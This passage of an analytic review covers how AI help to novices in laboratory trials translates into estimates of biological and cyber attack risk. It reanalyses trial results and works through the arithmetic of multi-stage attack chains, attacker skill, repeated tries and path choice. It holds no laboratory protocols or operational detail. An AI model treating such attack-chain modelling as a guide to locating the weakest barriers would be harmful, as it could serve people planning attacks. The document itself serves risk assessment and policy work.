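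Because stages multiply, a reader may be tempted to apply this figure to each of the three core tasks. Rounding it to 1.4 gives an overall factor of 1.4³ = 2.7, and cubing the limits of the interval gives a range from 0.4 to 18. This calculation should exclude the trial's other two tasks, the warm-up and the measurement, which would raise the result to 5.4.

The extrapolation is unsafe even with the right number of tasks. The same model estimates an AI effect of 1.32 times for the whole core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped at all. This is lower than its estimate of 1.42 times for one typical task, partly because the sequence estimate covers these three tasks, including one at which the AI group did worse, while the typical-task estimate is for a hypothetical new task.

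Cubing also counts some of the help twice. The AI group was 1.54 times as likely to produce the virus, partly because it was 1.25 times as likely to grow cells, which had to be done first. Among people who had grown cells, the virus rate was 21% without AI and 26% with it, a ratio of 1.23. The 1.54 therefore already includes the gain in growing cells, and multiplying it by 1.25 counts that gain again.

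The top of the range, 18, is impossible. It assumes that AI multiplies the success rate on each task by 2.62, but 55% of people succeeded at growing cells without AI, so that rate could rise by a factor of at most 1.8. The range also assumes that the estimate is wrong in the same direction and by the same amount for all three tasks. If the errors were unrelated, the range would shrink to roughly 0.9 to 8. The right range is probably between these two, because the interval around the estimate reflects both uncertainty about how much AI helps in general, which all the tasks share, and differences between tasks.

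Of the 53 people who grew cells with AI, 4 went on to complete the sequence, compared with 5 of the 42 who grew cells without it. The lower share with AI would fit AI helping mainly the weaker participants, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

### Moving the line between two steps

The DNA task shows that a trial's apparent findings can depend on the choice of stages. Participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then do the work by hand. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with AI requested the right materials but only 12 of those 56 completed the task, so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle.

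In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked which items participants had used. Many participants counted as correct had requested a mix of right and wrong items, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination that could have worked.

| Analysis | Right choice | Success by hand after the right choice | Whole task |
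|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56 of 77 (73%) | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 77 (16%) |
| Reanalysis | 29 of 77 (38%) | 12 of 29 (41%) | 12 of 77 (16%) |

Both rows have the same end result but lead to very different forecasts. If a better AI model gave everyone the right choice and changed nothing else, success at the task would rise from 16% to 21% on the original figures and to 41% on the corrected ones.

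The second forecast is probably too high. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the others, and so better at the laboratory work too. For a similar reason, Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper bound on the success rate at the laboratory step. They also report that models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. That supports their expectation that a new trial could find more uplift, although better advice has not yet improved anyone's results.

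### How people read the result

Hong and colleagues concluded that AI models from mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work, though the models may have helped a little. They warned against treating the result as a worst case, since models were improving and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Some people made little use of the models, and 40% never uploaded a picture to ask what was going wrong. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, which is some evidence against the idea that more use alone would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

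Righetti, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), called the trial very informative, partly because it measured how well novices do without AI, a number experts had disagreed widely about. He also thought the trial suggested that current risk was lower than most experts had inferred from AI's scores on biology tests. His main reservations were that real attackers might learn to use AI better than the participants did, and that the trial covered only novices. A trial of whether AI helps teams of experts would be much harder to run.

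The result surprised forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, taken before the results came out. The median forecast for the core sequence was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

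They also predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the sequence if someone repeated the trial in 2026. If they are right, a repeat of the same size would again depend on about five people in each group and would have little chance of detecting a modest effect.

Other readers have compared the trial with a study of novices working only on computers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites that study's finding that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. The comparison is reasonable, but 4.16 is a ratio of accuracy on questions, and it gives little indication of how many more people would pass a stage that needed both a correct answer and laboratory skill. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies,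 calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to test the question empirically.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and Righetti has proposed repeating such trials about every six months. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using newer models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan with one of two AI models, but it included no laboratory work. The company concluded that neither model gave material help, but noted the small sample and one extreme result, which are also reasons to doubt a finding of no help. It said its laboratory trials for more capable models were at an early stage.

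## How AI help at one stage changes the whole estimate

The researchers estimated from the laboratory trial that AI makes novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The same help can leave the end-to-end probability of an attack unchanged, raise it by the measured amount, or raise it by several times as much, depending on the assumptions about attackers.

### Uplift in a simple product

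If AI multiplies one conditional probability in the chain by u and the others stay the same, the end-to-end probability also rises by a factor of u. In the four-stage example, where an attempt succeeds 0.8% of the time, doubling the chance of passing either A or C raises the success rate to 1.6%, although A is an easier stage than C.

Because no probability can exceed 1, the uplift at a stage that attackers already pass with probability p is at most 1/p.

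| Stage | Chance without AI | Largest possible uplift | End-to-end probability if the stage becomes certain | Uplift from ten extra percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 5 times | 4% | 1.5 times |
| B | 0.5 | 2 times | 1.6% | 1.2 times |
| C | 0.1 | 10 times | 8% | 2 times |
| D | 0.8 | 1.25 times | 1% | 1.13 times |

When AI helps at several stages, the factors multiply. An uplift of 1.5 times at each of the first three stages raises the end-to-end probability by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4, from 0.8% to 2.7%.

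Analysts often look for the bottleneck, the stage that stops the most attempts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a study of cyberattacks that finds the most critical steps and then measures how much AI cuts the cost of carrying them out. Although the hardest stage has the most room for improvement, an uplift of 1.2 at each of B and D, the two easiest stages, multiplies the total by 1.44, slightly more than an uplift of 1.4 at C would. A study that tested only C would miss the gains at B and D.

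Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the same arithmetic to biological attacks. They want AI companies to share a common way of deciding when a model needs stricter safeguards. They split an attack into six stages and argue that chatbots mainly help where the barrier is information, while the barriers at the other stages are mostly physical or depend on hands-on skill. They conclude that even very large uplift at the information stages may not raise the end-to-end probability much while success at the physical stages remains very unlikely.

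That is true of the rise in percentage points but not of the ratio. Suppose an attack has two information stages with a 0.5 chance each and three physical stages with a 0.05 chance each. The end-to-end probability is one in 32,000. If AI makes both information stages certain, it becomes one in 8,000, which is still small but four times as high. Help with information can't raise it any further, but raising each physical stage from 0.05 to 0.1 would multiply the total by eight. Anterola and colleagues think laboratory automation and biological design software are already weakening the physical barriers, so they treat those barriers as a time-limited reassurance.

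Many of the experts Righetti interviewed for the GovAI model compared the barriers to layers of Swiss cheese. No single barrier blocks every attempt, and removing one matters less when the others are strong. The effects of removing two or more multiply, so he built AI scenarios that lower several barriers together.

All of this assumes that the other conditional probabilities stay the same. They changed in the invented split of graduates used earlier to examine Righetti's model, so an elevenfold uplift in the laboratory raised the number passing both stages only sixfold.

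### When attackers differ in skill

Suppose 5% of attackers are skilled and pass each of four stages with probability 0.8, while the other 95% pass each with probability 0.1. Suppose also that AI doubles the weaker group's chance of passing each stage and leaves the skilled group's chances unchanged.

| | Chance per stage | All four stages | Chance per stage with AI | All four with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
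| Skilled (5%) | 0.8 | 41% | 0.8 | 41% | none |
| Everyone else (95%) | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.16% | 16 times |
| All attackers, true figure | | 2.06% | | 2.20% | 1.07 times |
| All attackers, averaging first | 0.135 | 0.033% | 0.23 | 0.28% | 8.4 times |

An analyst who averages each stage over all attackers and then multiplies gets a baseline 62 times too low and an uplift factor of 8.4. The true factor is 1.07, because skilled attackers account for more than 99% of the successes before AI, and AI does not help them. If AI made one stage certain for the weaker group, the total would rise by only 4%, while the calculation with averages would give a sevenfold rise.

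The uplift in the total is an average of the groups' own uplifts, weighted by each group's share of the successes before AI:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

Here the weaker group has 0.46% of the successes and an uplift of 16, so U = 0.9954 × 1 + 0.0046 × 16 = 1.07. Because each group is weighted by its share of successes, a group can make up nearly all the attackers and still have almost no weight.

The same formula reproduces the GovAI model's result. With Righetti's central values, people with biology doctorates account for 76.3% of the risk without AI, science graduates for 20.3% and everyone else for 3.4%. AI multiplies the risk from these groups by 2, 22 and 40 respectively, for a weighted average of 7.4. If he had pooled the three groups and used their average success rates, the yearly chance of an epidemic would have been 0.09% without AI instead of 0.15%, and 1.0% with AI instead of 1.1%,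 so the uplift would have been 11.7 instead of 7.4.

The same reasoning applies to persistence. Righetti calculates that, without AI, only about 8% of graduates who start would keep trying for at least a year, but they would account for 63% of the graduates' expected laboratory successes. Doubling the chance of success for this 8% alone would raise the graduates' total by 63%, while doubling it for the 84% who give up within six months would raise it by only 15%. But those who give up early have the most room to improve, since their chance of success is below 1%. Righetti therefore thinks that AI would have to speed novices up a great deal within the first three to six months to have a large effect.

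When they planned the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that people with AI would succeed at the three core tasks 58%, 85.5% and 63% of the time. Multiplying their assumed rates gives a 13% chance of completing all three tasks without AI and 31% with it, a 2.4-fold uplift. With the correlation they assumed between two of the tasks, they expected 18.8% and 40.4%, a 2.1-fold uplift. The uplift was smaller because the correlation raised the figure without AI by a larger proportion.

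In the two-group example, the uplift is as low as 1.07 only because the groups are so far apart. If instead 5% of attackers pass each stage with probability 0.8, 15% with probability 0.4 and 80% with probability 0.1, the end-to-end probability is 2.4%. If AI doubles the per-stage probabilities of the two less skilled groups, the middle group matches the most skilled, and the end-to-end probability rises 3.4-fold to 8.3%. Averaging the groups' probabilities before multiplying the stages would still exaggerate the uplift, giving a factor of 10.

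Real attackers probably have many levels of skill. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about an AI model for designing proteins, cites a 2020 result by Sandberg and Nelson that if attackers' skill follows a power law, with many at the low end and a few far above them, making several steps easier in effect shortens the chain. Such a population always includes some people just below the level the chain demands, like the middle group in the example. But making steps easier can have a much smaller effect than removing them. In a plain product of seven steps with a 0.3 chance each, removing four would multiply the end-to-end probability by about 123, while raising four from 0.3 to 0.45 would multiply it by about five.

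Averaging exaggerates the uplift only if AI mainly helps weaker attackers. If AI raises the skilled group's chance in the first example from 0.8 to 0.9 at each stage and doesn't help the others, the total probability rises by a factor of 1.6, while the estimate from averages rises by a factor of 1.16.

There is little evidence about whom AI helps most. In the laboratory trial, the researchers found no sign that AI's effect on the cell-growing task depended on a participant's reasoning test score. AI's estimated effect was smaller for people with more biology experience, though the uncertainty interval easily included no difference. All the participants were novices, so the trial could not show whether AI would help people with doctorates as much.

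In their biological model, Anterola and colleagues give each tier of attacker, from novices to state programmes, its own probabilities. They treat their cyber model differently, writing that each probability is conditional on passing the earlier stages but also that the model neglects correlation between stages. These two statements conflict, because a conditional probability already includes the correlation.

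### Several tries and several routes

In a simple product, the attacker also gets only one try at each stage. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing a stage within n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. As n grows, doubling p raises this chance by a smaller factor.

| Tries allowed | Chance of passing at 0.1 per try | At 0.2 per try | Uplift at the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
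| 1 | 10% | 20% | 2 times |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 65% | 89% | 1.4 times |
| 30 | 96% | 99.9% | 1.04 times |

Repeated tries reduce the uplift only when they make passing the stage likely. If each try has a one in 1,000 chance, ten tries give about a 1% chance of passing, and doubling the chance per try raises that to almost 2%.

AI may also make each try quicker. An attacker who has time for 20 tries instead of ten, each with a 0.1 chance of success, passes the stage 88% of the time, almost as often as if the chance per try had doubled.

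In the laboratory trial, which allowed unlimited tries, participants needed a median of four tries to succeed at growing cells without AI and three with it. The success rates of 55% and 69% therefore include the effect of repetition. If everyone had made exactly four independent tries, these rates would correspond to 18% and 25% per try, an uplift of 1.39 instead of 1.25. An analyst who used 1.25 as the uplift per try in a model would count the effect of repetition twice. A ratio from a written test with one answer per person will probably exaggerate the uplift at a stage that attackers can repeat.

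Tries may not be independent. Suppose half of all attackers misunderstand something and will fail however often they try, while the other half have a 0.1 chance per try. With ten tries, 33% of all attackers pass the stage. If AI doubles the chance per try for those who can succeed, 45% pass. If it only corrects the misunderstanding, 65% pass, double the original rate despite the repeated tries. Similarly, in the trial's DNA task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI ever used a combination of materials that could have worked.

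The formula for repeated tries also applies to a stage that attackers can pass by any of several routes. Anterola and colleagues treat two of their six stages this way, and point out that using the probability of a single route underestimates the end-to-end probability. Three independent routes with a 0.1 chance each give a 27% chance of passing. If AI doubles the chance on one route, the chance of passing rises to 35%, an uplift of 1.3 at the stage. If it doubles the chance on all three, the uplift is 1.8.

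The formula assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently and that an attacker can try them all. If the same lack of skill blocks every route, having three adds little to the chance of success, but AI that supplies the skill removes that obstacle from all of them at once.

### When attackers can change paths

An earlier example compared fixed shares of attempts with attackers who choose the better path. Its two paths had end-to-end probabilities of 0.010 and 0.008. Suppose AI helps only with the second path.

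| Uplift on the second path | Its new probability | Total uplift with attempts split 50–50 | Total uplift if attackers choose the better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.0096 | 1.09 times | none |
| 1.5 times | 0.012 | 1.22 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 times | 0.024 | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 10 times | 0.080 | 5 times | 8 times |

If the share of attackers on each path is fixed, any improvement to the second path raises the estimate. If attackers choose the better path, none use the second until its uplift passes 1.25, and then all of them do. Fixed shares therefore overstate the effect of an uplift below about 1.56 and understate the effect of one above that.

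Evidence of a small uplift on an unpopular path therefore gives little reassurance about the next AI model. An uplift of 1.2 changes nothing in this example, but a slightly better AI model could make every attacker switch to that path.

AI could also raise the overall chance of success by telling attackers which path is better. If they had been picking at random between two paths with success chances of 0.010 and 0.008, good advice would raise their average chance from 0.009 to 0.010. If the second path had a chance of only 0.001, the advice would raise the average from 0.0055 to 0.010, or about 1.8 times. No stage would have become easier, so testing each stage separately would not detect the gain.

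Attackers may also choose a more damaging target instead of an easier path. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the term "target uplift" for AI's help in attacking larger, more valuable and better-defended victims. The risk can then rise even though the success rate falls. If attackers move from a target with a 10% chance of success to one with a 5% chance but four times the damage, the expected harm doubles.

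### More attempts

The same cybersecurity paper separates "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success per attack, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also treats the number of attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage as separate quantities, and combines them by simulation. For a group of similar attackers, the uplift in expected harm is the product of the uplifts in attempts, success and harm per success.

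With five attempts a decade and an end-to-end probability of 0.008, the expected number of successes is 0.04 a decade. Doubling either the attempts or the chance of success gives 0.08, and doubling both gives 0.16. Each change alone would add 0.04, and the remaining 0.04 of the 0.12 increase occurs only when both happen.

New attackers may be less capable than the existing ones. In the example with 5% skilled attackers, 100 attempts produce an average of 2.06 successes without AI and 2.20 with it. If AI also attracts another 100 attempts, all from the weaker group, the average rises only to 2.36. If those extra attempts had the original mix of skill, the average would double from 2.20 to 4.4.

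In his AI case, Righetti doubled the graduates' rate of trying, while their laboratory success rises elevenfold. He suggests that future models formally link the two. The estimate depends heavily on how much the rate of trying changes.

| Graduates' rate of trying with AI | Increase in risk from graduates | Yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11 times | 0.34% |
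| Doubled (Righetti's assumption) | 22 times | 0.69% |
| Rises in proportion to laboratory success | 121 times | 3.8% |

Restricting access to a model reduces the number of attackers who can benefit from it. Anterola and colleagues represent this with one multiplier for the harm that AI enables. It is 1 for a model that anyone can use over the internet, lower for a model with restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify. With a single multiplier, a restriction cuts every group's contribution by the same proportion. In the GovAI model, people with biology doctorates account for only 12% of the risk that AI adds, so safeguards that stopped everyone except them from getting help would remove 88% of it.

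### What each case includes

Anterola and colleagues found no published exercise in biology that covers the full chain, estimates each stage separately, states an explicit baseline and has been validated across companies. They consider a 2024 RAND study the closest biological equivalent to a similar exercise on cyberattacks. It compared attack plans that people wrote with and without AI help and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The study rated whole plans, so its results cannot go into a model that needs a probability for each stage.

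The table lists the cases from the earlier sections. The DHS, Bunn and Mueller estimates include no AI help, but their assumptions determine how such help would change their results. No case includes attackers who switch to whichever path AI has made best. The decision trees in the National Academies review could represent this, but they were designed before chatbots existed.

| Case | Differences in skill | Repeated tries or alternative routes | Choice of path | Number of attempts | What it leaves out |
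|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS tree, 2006 | Type of group affects ten later stages | Repeat attacks after a success | Fixed probabilities | Depends on type of group | Response to new defences; errors the experts share |
| Bunn | None; same odds for every attempt | One route per attempt | Fixed shares of four routes | Fixed rate, which policies can lower | Switching routes after a failure |
| Mueller | None | One try at each barrier | One path | Up to 1,000, all with the same odds | Unusually capable groups |
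| Walsh's calculation from OpenAI's scores | None; stages drawn independently | None | One path | Not included | Carrying out the plan |
| Anthropic's planning trial, 2025 | Average score for each group | None | Not modelled | Not included | Laboratory work |
| Righetti | Three levels of education | Length of time people keep trying | Not included | Doubles with AI, except for people with doctorates | Switching paths; states and larger groups |
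| Hong and colleagues | Present among the participants | Unlimited tries | Not included | Not included | Obtaining materials; setting up a laboratory; experts |
| Anterola and colleagues, biological model | Separate probabilities for each tier | Alternative routes at two stages | Not included | In the formula, but without a value | Values for attempts and deaths |
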